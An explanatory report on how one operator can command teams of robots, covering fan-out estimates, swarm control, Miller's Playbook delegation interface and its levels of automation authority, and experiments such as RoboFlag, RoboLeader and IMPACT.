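# Commanding robot teams as a unit through plays, delegation interfaces and swarm control

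## Why attending to robots one at a time limits their number

A robot team is a group of drones, ground vehicles or other machines that work on the same job, such as searching a damaged building, watching an area or monitoring a waterway. Most such teams still need an operator, a person who gives the robots their goals, supervises them and steps in when they have trouble. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, cites cases ranging from two or three operators for a single robot to one operator for 12 to 16 robots.

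Designers have broadly two ways to increase the number of robots one operator can handle. The operator can keep dealing with each robot in turn, but faster and less often, or can command the team as a unit, giving one instruction whose details the robots work out among themselves. Much of the case for the second approach is that the time spent on each robot adds up when the operator deals with them in turn, which limits their number.

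### Neglect tolerance and interaction time

Under manual control, the operator steers the machine directly, such as by flying a drone with a joystick, and has little attention left for a second one. Under supervisory control, the machine steers itself while the operator plans, sets goals and changes them as needed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, expect an operator to handle more vehicles under supervisory control, because manual control uses attention for low-level skills.

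The operator attends to a robot, leaves it alone, and returns before its performance drops too far. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define two durations that describe this cycle. Neglect time (NT), which expresses a robot's neglect tolerance as a duration, is the expected time the operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time the operator must then spend on the robot to bring it back to peak performance.

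Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, split interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and picking the one that needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command is a minor part of this time once there are several robots, so a quicker menu or a better joystick saves relatively little.

Neglect tolerance depends heavily on how far ahead the operator can instruct the robot. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes, and interrupted them at intervals with arithmetic problems or another robot. Some students steered by joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a series of points was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity, while robots under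 the other two schemes had dropped to zero or close to it. Neglect tolerance also depends on the environment and the operator's standards, as well as on the robot itself. Clutter in the maze shortened the time a robot could be neglected, and an operator who will accept worse work can leave a robot alone for longer.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out, FO, is the number of robots one operator can handle when each needs attention in turn. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can serve as many others as there are interaction times in its neglect time. Adding back the robot itself gives the standard estimate:

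FO = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works acceptably for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can serve four others in those 60 seconds, so the fan-out is five. With a sixth robot, serving the other five would take 75 seconds, and every robot would spend 15 seconds of each cycle performing below an acceptable level. With 100 robots, each would have to work acceptably for 99 × 15 = 1,485 seconds, or about 25 minutes, without attention. If they could still manage only 60 seconds, the operator would have about 0.6 seconds for each robot, which is hardly enough to find the right one on a screen.

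Olsen and Wood's original equation instead divided activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command, by interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it. If it stands still during that time, the "+ 1" disappears.

Olsen and Wood tested the equation by having groups of eight people compete for cash prizes. Each person used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze, and fan-out was the average number of robots moving. Fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a path around obstacles within sensor range. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the figures were 1.8 and 9.1. The effort per interaction, which they computed from the other two quantities, did not differ significantly between robot types, so the gain came from the robots' own abilities. Even with the more capable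 robots in the less cluttered maze, about half of the 18 were idle on average.

The estimate's strong assumptions include that the robots are alike and that they are independent. Crandall and colleagues relax the first assumption for mixed teams, which are feasible if each robot can run unattended for long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Independence is harder to relax. It means that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. This condition failed in one of their experiments, where people with three robots in complicated mazes placed them in different regions, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and finished sooner than the model predicted.

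The assumption that does the most damage is that no robot ever waits. Robots do not fall into difficulty at tidy intervals, and an operator who is busy with one may not notice that another has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting time, WT, into the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of 15 seconds cuts the fan-out from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell studied 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, using one of four levels of automation. Counting the waits lowered estimated capacity by between 36 and 67 percent. The 36 percent drop occurred at the highest level of automation, where the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. These percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, but the gap between the causes of waiting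 is large. Waits that arose because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue behind another drone.

Even a correct maximum is a poor target for team size. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, the formula allowed ten robots, but the team got the most done when the operator ran only five. The operator used the spare time to return to robots early, while they were still working well, and improve their performance further. The ratio of one half depends on the model's settings, but the result fits the human data described by Sycara and Lewis in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, where performance per robot declines smoothly as the team grows, with no sudden drop at the fan-out number.

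Robots can now run unattended for much longer than in these early experiments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, records 2,472 seconds of running time against 21 seconds of human intervention on the task that was easiest to supervise, and 1,365 against 42 on the hardest. Treated as NT and IT, those figures would let one operator handle well over a hundred robots on the first task and about 33 on the second. The paper more cautiously estimates that ten robots would keep an operator busy for between 8.5 and 31 percent of the time, and warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long the waits could be. Its measurements also come from a single robot.

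In practice, a project can need considerably more people per robot. In *HELP* (2026), another robot-learning project, two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor, watches for trouble and resets the equipment, while the other takes over individual robots through a virtual-reality interface. The two projects differ too much for a direct comparison, and the formula leaves out the physical work of resetting equipment. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect from Cummings and Mitchell's waiting times.

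### How effort grows with the team

Longer neglect tolerance lets one operator handle more robots, but each additional robot still adds work. Command complexity is how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. The idea and its notation come from computer science, which classifies algorithms by how their running time grows with the size of the problem.

An operator's work is O(n) when it grows in proportion to the number of robots. Managing robots that search separate areas is O(n), because each robot needs the same amount of attention. So is any decision that a person must make robot by robot, such as approving a target or confirming that a camera image shows a victim. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* that the fan-out estimate applies to O(n) work. An advantage of such work is that a second operator can take half the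 robots.

Better scheduling also helps with O(n) work, up to a point. Sycara and Lewis modeled the operator as a server with a queue of robots needing repair, and tested different displays in a simulated rescue mission. Operators did better with a list of every robot in trouble than with a display that showed requests one at a time in order of arrival. When repairs differed in length, directing operators to the shortest repair first worked about as well on each measure as the best alternative. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, concludes that scheduling improved performance by less than the theory predicted. Even a perfect schedule would only reduce the work each additional robot creates, because every robot would still need individual attention.

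The operator's effort is constant, O(1), when one action can command any number of robots. The usual example is drawing a region on a map for the team to search, which takes the same effort for five drones as for five hundred.

The operator's effort can also grow faster than the number of robots, which Sycara and Lewis write as O(>n). This happens when robots depend on each other and the operator has to coordinate them. For example, two robots might push a box, one at each corner. When one pushes, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other robot push to straighten it, and by then the first robot needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis leave this kind of control out of their research because they expect it to be extremely difficult even for small teams.

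How quickly the operator's effort grows with the number of robots depends on the task and the interface at least as much as on the robots. In Sycara and Lewis's example of a group of drones, designating a search area takes the same effort however many drones there are, while setting a route for each drone takes effort proportional to their number. If the operator must adjust the routes so that all the drones attack at the same moment, the effort grows faster than the number of drones.

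### What constant effort requires

A region marked on a map doesn't specify which drone takes which part, how each gets there, or what happens when two paths cross. If the operator doesn't make these decisions, the drones must. At a minimum, they need to avoid obstacles and each other, exchange information and coordinate their movements locally, largely without error between commands. Each exception, where an individual robot needs a human decision or repair, brings back some of the effort that grows with team size.

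Keeping the operator's effort constant as robots are added also reduces flexibility. Sycara and Lewis note that a group which coordinates itself is hard to command outside a narrow set of cases, such as moving all the robots from one place to another, because its designers have set its goals and behaviours in advance. Command is also only part of the operator's job. One stroke on a map can launch a hundred cameras, but a person or a program still has to examine the images. According to Sycara, using the information that came back took 77 percent of the human effort in operations with the Predator, an American military drone.

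Splitting the team reduces the advantage. An operator who divides 100 robots into four groups has four commands to give and four situations to keep in mind. The effort grows with the number of groups, and with one robot per group it is O(n) again. Kolling and colleagues therefore place control of a divided swarm somewhere between O(1) and O(n), or "potentially worse". It would be worse if the groups got in each other's way or had to act in sequence, because the operator would then have to coordinate them by hand, as with the box.

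Designers often assume, without measuring it, that an operator's effort stays constant as the number of robots grows. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes a system in which a person stirs a virtual fluid by hand to guide a group of robots. In principle, this takes the same effort for any number of robots, but every evaluation used 16, and the paper acknowledges that it has not shown that effort stays constant.

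### Planned teams and swarms

Robots can coordinate themselves as a planned team or as a swarm. A planned team has explicit goals, and its robots form plans for the group and for each member. They can have different abilities and take different roles. In a swarm, each robot follows local rules for responding to its surroundings and neighbours, and the group's behaviour arises from these responses without any such plan. In flocking, the standard example, robots travel together by avoiding collisions, matching their neighbours' velocity and staying close to them, though no robot holds a description of the flock. A member of a planned team could often do something useful alone, but a member of a swarm probably could not.

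Planned teams have to communicate to agree on who does what, and Sycara and Lewis report that this makes large teams prohibitively slow. A swarm avoids this because each robot coordinates only with its neighbours. But its behaviour is, in their phrase, "baked in" at design time, and people find it difficult to influence once the robots are running.

Kolling and colleagues identify four ways in which an operator can command a swarm all the same:

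- The operator can switch the whole swarm from one behaviour to another, for example from spreading out to gathering at a point.
- The operator can change a global parameter, a number in the robots' shared control rule such as the distance they keep from each other.
- The operator can place virtual signals in the environment, for instance beacons that attract or repel any robot nearby.
- The operator can steer one or a few leaders, swarm members whose movements influence the rest.

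A swarm sometimes does better if the operator waits before giving the next command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. The reasoning behind the fan-out estimate therefore does not apply to the timing of these commands. With a planned team, the operator can instead use a single command to call a play, a named, pre-defined team behaviour with a goal, roles and adjustable details.

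## How a play turns one command into a plan for every vehicle

When an operator names a play, software has to turn that short instruction into a job, a route and a timetable for each vehicle. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a program called Playbook that does this. According to the paper, a military drone over Afghanistan at the time needed four or five people to control it in flight. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was funding work to let one person control five or more unmanned combat aircraft. The idea behind Playbook comes from team sports. A quarterback names a play, which sets a goal and a range of acceptable behaviour for each player, and the players work out the rest on the field.

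A command passes through the system in this order:

1. The operator calls a play through the Playbook interface, choosing a task and filling in some of its details.
2. The shared task model gives the call its meaning. It is a structured description of the tasks the vehicles can perform, and both the interface and the planning software work from it.
3. The mission analysis component, an automated planner, checks whether the vehicles can do what the operator asked and fills in whatever the operator left open.
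4. The event handler takes the finished plan and adjusts it from moment to moment while the vehicles carry it out.
5. The vehicles' control software turns those instructions into movements of the aircraft and their sensors.

### The shared task model

Analysts of human work often draw up task models, but usually of what the person does. Playbook's model describes what the vehicles do, because the operator uses it to command them. The published example covers a team of unmanned combat aircraft, and part of it looks like this:

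- Perform Mission, by one of:
  - Combat Air Patrol
  - Air Attack
  - Ground Attack, which consists of:
    - Ingress (the flight in): Take Off, Assemble (optional), Fly to Objective, Prepare for Split
    - Defence Suppression (optional), by one of: Artillery Support, Decoy, Auxiliary Attack
    - Target Attack
    - Egress (the flight out)

Each level breaks the task above it into smaller ones, some of which have a required order. The aircraft must take off before they do anything else, and if they assemble, they do so before flying to the objective. Assemble and Defence Suppression are optional, so a plan without them still counts as a ground attack. A plan that includes Defence Suppression must use artillery, a decoy or an extra attack, the only methods the model contains for that task.

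Tasks also have blanks for details. Fly to Objective has a blank for the location. Achieve Speed, a task much lower in the hierarchy, covers any speed the aircraft can fly until someone enters a number. Start and end times are hard to fill in because nobody knows far in advance when most of the small tasks will happen.

Planning a mission means choosing among the branches and filling in the blanks, and the operator rarely needs to finish either job. A fully specified plan would include details such as a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42, and it would be out of date long before take-off. Miller and colleagues remark that the only practical examples of such plans are records of missions already flown. The operator instead needs a partial plan with enough detail for the software to complete it. "Fly a mission" is too little, but "Fly a ground attack on this target" may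 be enough, depending on how capable the planner is.

### How far down the model goes

Playbook breaks tasks into smaller tasks, with one stopping level for the operator and another for the machine.

The operator's level is the lowest task a person can or would want to command. That might be "achieve this speed" in one application and "move to this position" in another. The machine's level is the lowest task the automation must reason about to make the vehicle behave as intended. To change an aircraft's speed, for example, the automation has to set the flaps, trim tabs and fuel flow, which no operator supervising a team wants to think about. Playbook's planner can stop somewhat above the machine's level, at the level of detail the event handler accepts as input, because the event handler makes the finer choices in real time.

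The two levels can coincide, but the machine's is usually lower. The machine always makes the choices between them. Above the operator's level, either the operator or the machine can make each choice, and the interface is meant to let the operator make as many or as few as time allows. Miller and colleagues expect a senior officer with many aircraft to work near the top of the hierarchy and a junior one to inspect the plan almost to the bottom.

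### Completing a partial plan

The planner combines two standard techniques. Hierarchical task network planning breaks a high-level task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still, until it reaches the level where the machine stops. Constraint propagation tracks how each choice affects the remaining fuel, time and equipment, so an early decision can rule out a later one.

While the operator builds a plan, the planner can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. When the operator hands over the partial plan, the planner completes it and must follow every instruction the operator gave. It chooses between workable plans based on how much of the available resources each one uses. If no plan can satisfy every instruction, the planner reports why, and the operator can withdraw a choice and try again.

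In the prototype, the operator first chooses one of three missions. For Airfield Denial (putting an enemy airfield out of use), the operator must then mark a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map before pressing "Finish Plan". A workable plan took as few as five selections, one for the mission and four for the points. That number doesn't depend on the size of the team if the planner picks the aircraft, but an operator who prefers to pick them must drag each one into a workspace.

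The finished plan goes to the event handler, which can make small corrections on its own, but larger surprises need the planner again. Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, a later account of the same prototype, describes a future planner that would monitor the mission continuously and report when equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action had made the plan unlikely to succeed. The prototype was a tool for planning on the ground before take-off and did not yet do this.

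### Five ways to delegate

Choosing a task from a menu is only one way to tell a subordinate what to do. Miller distinguishes five, and attaches a duty to each:

| What the operator gives | Example | What the subordinate owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Put this airfield out of action | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A full or partial plan | Fly an airfield-denial mission | Carry out the plan, whatever comes of it, or report that it can't |
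| A negative constraint | Do not fly through this valley | Keep to the prohibition, or report that it can't |
| A positive constraint | Use this staging point | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Priorities, stated as a policy | Reconnaissance traffic matters more than routine weather reports | Get the best result as the policy measures it |

A subordinate given a goal, such as putting an airfield out of action by the end of the day, must achieve that result, whereas one given a plan to bomb it only has to fly the mission, even if the bombs miss. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*, a system for directing three to six ground and air vehicles, leans towards goals because the operator asks for a camera on a target and leaves the driving directions to the software.

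A policy is the most abstract of the five. It suits an operator who can't foresee the situation well enough to name a goal but can say which outcomes would be better. Miller's example is a system that allocates scarce communications capacity on a battlefield. A commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise this to 0.8 when the request comes from a reconnaissance task and concerns one particular satellite and one particular division. The software checks these statements from most specific to least and uses the first that fits. Senior commanders can have policies too. A junior officer's policy might give a request 0.9, which the next commander's policy overrules with 0.5. If the top commander's policy then gives it 0.7 with an instruction to average, the request ends up at 0.6.

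Operators can combine these methods, and normally do when they call a play. Choosing Airfield Denial delegates a partial plan, and the four points on the map are positive constraints. The Playbook prototypes supported only these two methods. Supporting prohibitions would have required a fairly small addition. Supporting goals would have required changing the task model, which listed actions but left their purposes implicit. The policy system was separate software that Miller had not yet connected to Playbook.

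The operator also decides how freely the software may act on a command. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposes seven levels of authority. With full authority, the software acts and need not tell anyone. At "inform" it acts and reports, at "override" it acts unless the operator steps in, and at "approval" it waits for permission. At "recommend" it only suggests a plan, and the operator decides whether to use it and who carries it out. At "monitor" the operator plans and the software critiques the plan, and at "none" the operator delegates nothing.

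Different parts of one play can give the software different levels of authority. The software might need approval to launch an aircraft, then have full authority over the flight to the target. Standing rules can also cap its authority, for example by requiring a person to approve every weapon release. Its authority can also depend on who owns the equipment, so it may be free to use the unit's own drone but have to request one that belongs to the battalion. One approval can cover a whole plan, but if each vehicle needs separate approval, the operator's work again grows with the number of vehicles, or O(n).

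### One surveillance play, called two ways

Miller's example of a surveillance play is Overfly Target, which gets an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to photograph it. The play breaks down into Achieve Airborne, Fly to Target, Photograph Target and a closing task, Destage. Achieve Airborne can be done either by launching an aircraft or by taking over one already flying. Fly to Target is a series of flights from one waypoint to the next.

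Suppose an operator has five drones, two on the ground and three in the air, and wants pictures of three buildings. The planner can break the task down the same way for each building. On the first call, the operator chooses the play, marks the buildings and leaves everything else open. On the second, the operator also requires drone 2, which is on the ground, to photograph building A, and gives it three waypoints that take it around a school.

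| Choice | Called by name | Called with a route and one drone fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings to photograph | Operator | Operator |
| Which drone goes to building A | Planner | Operator |
| Which drones go to buildings B and C | Planner | Planner, from the other four |
| Whether to launch a drone for building A or divert one | Planner | Already settled, because drone 2 is on the ground |
| Route to building A | Planner | Operator sets the waypoints |
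| Routes to buildings B and C | Planner | Planner |
| Timing and camera direction | Planner and event handler | Planner and event handler |
| Flaps, trim and engine settings | Control software | Control software |

The first call takes four selections and the second takes eight. With the extra four, the operator gets a flight path that avoids the school, which the planner would avoid only by chance if the model contains no rule about schools. The extra selections take more time and can also make the planner fail. If drone 2 was the only one with enough fuel to reach building C, sending it to building A leaves no complete plan, and the planner has to report a failure even though each instruction was reasonable on its own.

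When an operator calls a play by name, the software makes a new plan rather than replaying a stored routine. In a simulator that Fern, Draper and colleagues used for experiments in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (2018), a play for watching a road generated new flight paths at each call from the current positions of the drones and the road. Their Surveillance play worked much like the two calls above. The operator picked one or more places to watch and either named the drones or let Playbook choose them, and the software then set the drones circling and pointed their cameras. In IMPACT, a later system for air, ground and sea vehicles, one program recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel use, and another plans its route, according to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022).

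A play can also give each vehicle a different role. NASA slides on Playbook describe a play for troops under attack, in which a Predator drone keeps watch and looks for a way out, a Shadow drone provides a picture of the situation, and a Fire Scout helicopter drops medical supplies. In another example from the slides, an operator attacking a target with separate tools arms the laser, points it, sends the coordinates to an armed drone, switches to that drone, arms the missile and fires. With a play, the operator selects "Prosecute Target" and fires. The play deliberately leaves firing to the operator. Fern and colleagues' version did the same, but locked the sensors on the target and put the laser and weapon on standby.

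### Does the analogy with human teams hold?

In *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) make the general case for this design. People who supervise other people can delegate a whole job or a small part of it, explain it at length or in a word, and change the arrangement as they go, but people who supervise machines seldom can. Miller and Parasuraman argue that a delegation interface, which lets operators hand over tasks at whatever level of detail they choose, would bring some of that flexibility to machines. They expect operators to understand the situation better, have a more even workload, and make better decisions about when to use the automation. They contrast delegation with adaptive automation, in which the system itself adjusts how much it does.

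Delegation also reduces what the operator has to be told. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that nobody can follow everything the automation does and still save mental effort. But once the operator has called a play, the operator and the automation share a description of what should happen, so reports can focus on departures from it. An anaesthetist supervising several operating rooms works in a similar way, reviewing the plans at the start, hearing brief updates, and accepting interruptions when something goes off plan.

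The analogy is weakest where it relies on what the subordinate already knows. A pilot who hears "ground attack" knows the usual phases of the mission, which a task model can supply, but also knows much that no one mentions at the briefing. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller (2014) concedes that the earlier picture of delegation to machines was too optimistic for this reason. He calls the missing knowledge the "backplane", meaning the rules, conventions and priorities people use to interpret an instruction.

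Miller's example is the Hail Mary, a football play in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Many different patterns of running and throwing would count as a Hail Mary. Shooting the opposing players might help it succeed, but captains don't need to forbid this, and it generally isn't in the rule book either. A quarterback who can't get the pass away may run with the ball instead. That is no longer a Hail Mary, but everyone on the team understands that the aim was to gain ground. People also recognise when to question an order. He imagines a subordinate replying, "I can do that but I may not come back", and checking that the supervisor really wants it done.

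Designers can build some of this knowledge into the machines. Many drones already fly to a set point if they lose the control signal, and warn the operator at "bingo" fuel, the level at which they need to head home. Miller suggests connecting such rules to the plays, so that the system warns the operator before starting a play that would take an aircraft down to bingo fuel. This would help, but designers have to think of each rule beforehand. The more rules they write, the closer delegation comes to ordinary programming, where the programmer has to foresee every contingency.

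This weakens one argument for the design. Miller points out in *Delegation Architectures* that delegation to subordinates has worked throughout history, especially in war. But those subordinates were people who already had the backplane, so their record is weak evidence that delegation works with subordinates that lack it. Both the 2002 description and *Delegation Architectures* also acknowledge that nobody had yet rigorously tested whether the prototypes improved performance.

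The analogy does hold for the structure of commands. An operator benefits from having a short name for a complicated activity, and from being able to refine it when there is time, whether or not the subordinate has common sense. A planner of this kind also has one advantage over a human subordinate, because it has no interests of its own that might lead it to misreport what it is doing. Some researchers doubt that a chain of command is the right starting point. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, put interdependence at the centre of teamwork between people and robots, whereas Miller describes delegation as inherently hierarchical.

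### Where the design breaks

Playbook copes best with a request that its planner can identify as infeasible. If the operator names targets beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the planner reports the problem before take-off. The operator still has to decide what to give up, which takes time, but no vehicle is in danger meanwhile. The planner checks only the limits in its model, so it will approve a flight into a storm if it has fuel figures but no weather data. A plan that was sound at take-off can also become impossible an hour later.

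A situation that fits no play is harder to handle. In principle, the operator could define a new play from existing tasks or from scratch, but the prototype didn't support this, and an emergency is a poor time to do it. The operator can instead call the closest play and constrain it, or build a plan from smaller tasks lower in the hierarchy. Building a plan works for anything the vehicles can do, but the operator may have to go back to instructing each vehicle in turn.

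The planner searches only among the methods in the task model, so it can't improvise as a quarterback would. In the combat example, if there is no artillery, no decoy and no spare aircraft for an extra attack, the planner has to report that it can't suppress the air defences, even though a pilot might think of flying in low behind a ridge. Researchers have since tested operators on events that their plays did not fit.

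An operator may also understand a play's name differently from how the model defines it. Miller gives a mild example in which the play Airfield Denial includes a flight in, which starts with a take-off. If the operator calls the play for a drone already circling nearby, a person would skip the take-off, but software needs some way to mark it as done. Miller listed this as a problem still to solve. The mistake is at least easy to see, since the plan would tell a flying aircraft to take off.

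Other mismatches leave no such trace. Miller and colleagues describe a pilot who orders an unmanned wingman to "Reconnoiter" an area, which leaves the wingman free to choose any path and speed. Suppose the pilot takes the word to mean looking without being seen, but the task model doesn't require the aircraft to stay hidden. The planner then produces a valid plan that sends the aircraft straight over the people it was supposed to watch. The feasibility check can't catch the error because it relies on the same task model. The pilot could catch it by reading the plan before approving it, but for a large team that means checking the vehicles' routes one by one.

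## What experiments found when operators used plays

When Miller and colleagues described Playbook in 2002, nobody had measured whether calling plays improved an operator's performance. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reported some of the first tests. Participants commanded up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag against an opponent with the same number of robots. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays through a simple version of Playbook, place waypoints by hand, or do both.

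Most experiments on plays date from 2005 to 2017 and used simulated vehicles with the abilities of that period. Better vehicles would change many of the scores, but the findings about how people act when they have plays, and when those plays fail, are probably less dated.

### Plays, waypoints or both

In the first RoboFlag experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. Those with the delegation interface succeeded more often and finished sooner. This was a fairly demanding test, since a fixed routine might work against one kind of opponent and fail against the other.

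Parasuraman and colleagues then found that operators performed best when they could both call plays and place waypoints by hand, though they reported a slightly higher workload. This was perhaps because they repeatedly had to decide which kind of control to use.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and in whether a play could go to a single robot or to several. People did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when they had four robots, but that advantage disappeared with eight.

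This result doesn't show that plays stop working at eight robots, because the experiment compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones. It is still a problem for the case for plays, since commanding robots together should help most with a larger team. The result could mean that operators with eight robots had no time to choose between several ways of giving a command, or that placing waypoints by hand had become too slow to be a useful option.

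In a 2006 follow-up, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman examined how much time operators lose when they switch strategy under different interfaces. Operators lost less time with the flexible interface, which is some evidence against the idea that a choice of methods slows people down.

### Directing robots in turn or as a subteam

In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) examined two styles of management in four experiments with 80 people. In the sequential style, the operator attends to each robot in turn. In the playbook style, the operator directs groups of robots and steps in when something fails. They use "playbook" more broadly than Miller does, for any case where a person commands robots as a group.

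One of the four is the maze experiment in which people with three robots beat the fan-out model's prediction by spreading the robots out. Goodrich and colleagues explain that the 23 participants did this because, in the most complicated mazes, they could not leave a manually controlled robot unattended for long enough to get round all three. They therefore ignored goals far from every robot, and reconsidered the whole arrangement when a new goal appeared. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to a zone defence in sport.

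The software in that experiment contained no plays. Operators invented the team plan themselves and still steered the robots one by one, so the result is evidence that overloaded operators start to think about the team as a unit. The experiment did not test whether they will use a team command that someone else has designed, and the next experiment's results on that question were less encouraging.

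Eleven people each managed three robots that had to tag three opponents wandering through a maze. Tagging an opponent took two robots at once. At random intervals, a game of Tetris interrupted the operators. In some versions of the task, operators had a command called Team-Move, which sent all three robots to a chosen point in roughly their current formation.

Very few people used Team-Move when the robots stopped at the end of the move. Those who did were effective while they were attending to the robots and ineffective during the interruptions. More people used it when each robot went back to wandering or following opponents on its own after the move. During the interruptions, robots in this version had many more contacts with opponents than robots with the same individual abilities but no team command. They had fewer contacts while the operators were attending to them, apparently because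 the operators spent that time planning.

Whether a team command was worth giving depended heavily on what the robots did after it ended. If a play leaves every vehicle idle when it finishes, they all need the operator's attention at once. Starting the play takes the same effort for any number of vehicles, but the effort at the end grows in proportion to that number.

The last of the four experiments tested how closely an operator should direct the robots within a play. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to reach three targets at the same time, or in a set order, while limiting their exposure to danger. The software worked out the possible paths and gave each a cost that rose with the risk. Participants used four displays:

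- a graph of each robot's cost against its arrival time
- a map on which they could change one robot's path, after which the others adjusted to keep the timing right
- a plain set of feasible arrival times
- bars for individual and total cost, which they could drag up or down

People found the map significantly harder work than the other displays and made worse plans with it. The map saved time only when some areas were off limits. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that an operator may do better by controlling the quantities that coordinate the team, such as timing and acceptable risk, than by changing one robot's behaviour within a play.

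That conclusion depends on how the experiment scored the plans. Plans with a higher total cost, as calculated by the software, were rated worse. The planner's model therefore already included everything that affected the score, apart from the restrictions that the experimenters announced. An operator who sends a drone round a school because the planner's model omits schools would get a worse score for doing the right thing. The result supports leaving paths to the planner when its model is complete, but it doesn't show how often that will be the case.

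### An agent between the operator and the robots

RoboLeader, a program from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, acts as a go-between, directing the robots for the operator. In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) tested it on a chase. Each of 28 participants had to corner a slow-moving truck in city streets using four simulated ground robots, while a drone overhead reported the truck's position. At the same time, participants watched video from all four robots and marked any armed insurgents they saw.

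The program first finds the intersections from which robots could approach the truck or block its escape. It calculates a path from every robot to each of those points (16 paths for four robots and four points). It then assigns the robot with the shortest path, then the next closest, and so on. It gives priority to blocking the escape routes, and any spare robot follows behind the truck. The program repeats these steps as the truck moves.

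Every participant tried four ways of working:

| How the robots got their orders | Participants who trapped the truck |
|---|---|
| The participant placed every waypoint | 63% |
| The participant chose each robot's destination and RoboLeader planned the route | 96% |
| The same, with bars showing how well the robots were closing in | 86% |
| RoboLeader proposed destinations and routes, which the participant could accept, change or reject | 86% |

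The three assisted versions average 89 percent, compared with 63 percent without help, a statistically significant difference. The gap between 96 and 86 percent amounts to about three people, so it is weak evidence that operators do better when they choose the destinations themselves than when they approve the program's choices.

Chen and colleagues rate the fully automated version as the most effective because it had the best scores for how well the robots surrounded the truck. RoboLeader calculated those scores, and they partly measured how many escape routes had a robot assigned to them, which is what its algorithm is designed to achieve. Full automation did no better than the other assisted versions on the simpler measure of whether the truck was trapped. The truck was moving at only about 3 miles per hour, and Chen and colleagues suggest that RoboLeader's help would have been more valuable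 with a faster one.

Success depended more on the operator when control was manual. Without help, 70 percent of frequent video-game players trapped the truck, compared with 43 percent of the others.

Participants rated their workload at 58 out of 100 with RoboLeader and 64 without it, but they found between 61 and 64 percent of the insurgents under every arrangement and answered questions about the situation equally well. In an earlier experiment, RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13 percent but made no significant difference to the number of targets people found. They found fewer targets with eight robots than with four. RoboLeader took over the routes, but each additional robot still gave the operator another video feed to watch.

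### IMPACT and a dozen vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of IMPACT, a play-based control station for one person defending a military base with drones, ground vehicles and boats. The vehicles patrol by default. When something happens, such as an unidentified boat approaching, the operator calls a play to take one or more of them off patrol and respond.

In the later version, the operator can click on a place or a vehicle on the map to open a menu of only the plays that apply to it. Suppose the operator asks for air surveillance of a building. The program that recommends a drone considers conditions such as weather as well as travel time and fuel use, and the route planner avoids no-fly zones. The route appears as a dashed line until the operator confirms it. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* describes another program that monitors the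 play's progress and alerts the operator if, for example, the drone is going to be late.

The operator can accept all of this or intervene at any point. For example, the software may lack information about poor visibility, so an operator who knows about it can ask for a different sensor or choose another vehicle. The operator can also build a play from its parts with little help from the software, or steer a vehicle by hand.

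The laboratory's first test used 13 plays and six vehicles. Six people completed a 20-minute mission in which they called about five plays. The second test used 25 plays and 12 vehicles, four each for air, ground and sea. Eight people with military experience trained for a full day, then completed two one-hour missions with IMPACT and two with a conventional control station that had no plays. With IMPACT they did better on several measures of mission performance, needed fewer mouse clicks to carry out their tasks, and found the system easier to use. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that the approach lets one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

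Twelve vehicles is more than the four to nine or so ground robots at which fan-out levels off in search tasks, according to a review that Chen and colleagues cite. But the two figures are for different jobs, because IMPACT's operator had a colleague, played by a member of the research team, who watched the vehicles' video and reported what was in it. In the RoboLeader experiments, watching the video was the part of the operator's job that a go-between did not improve.

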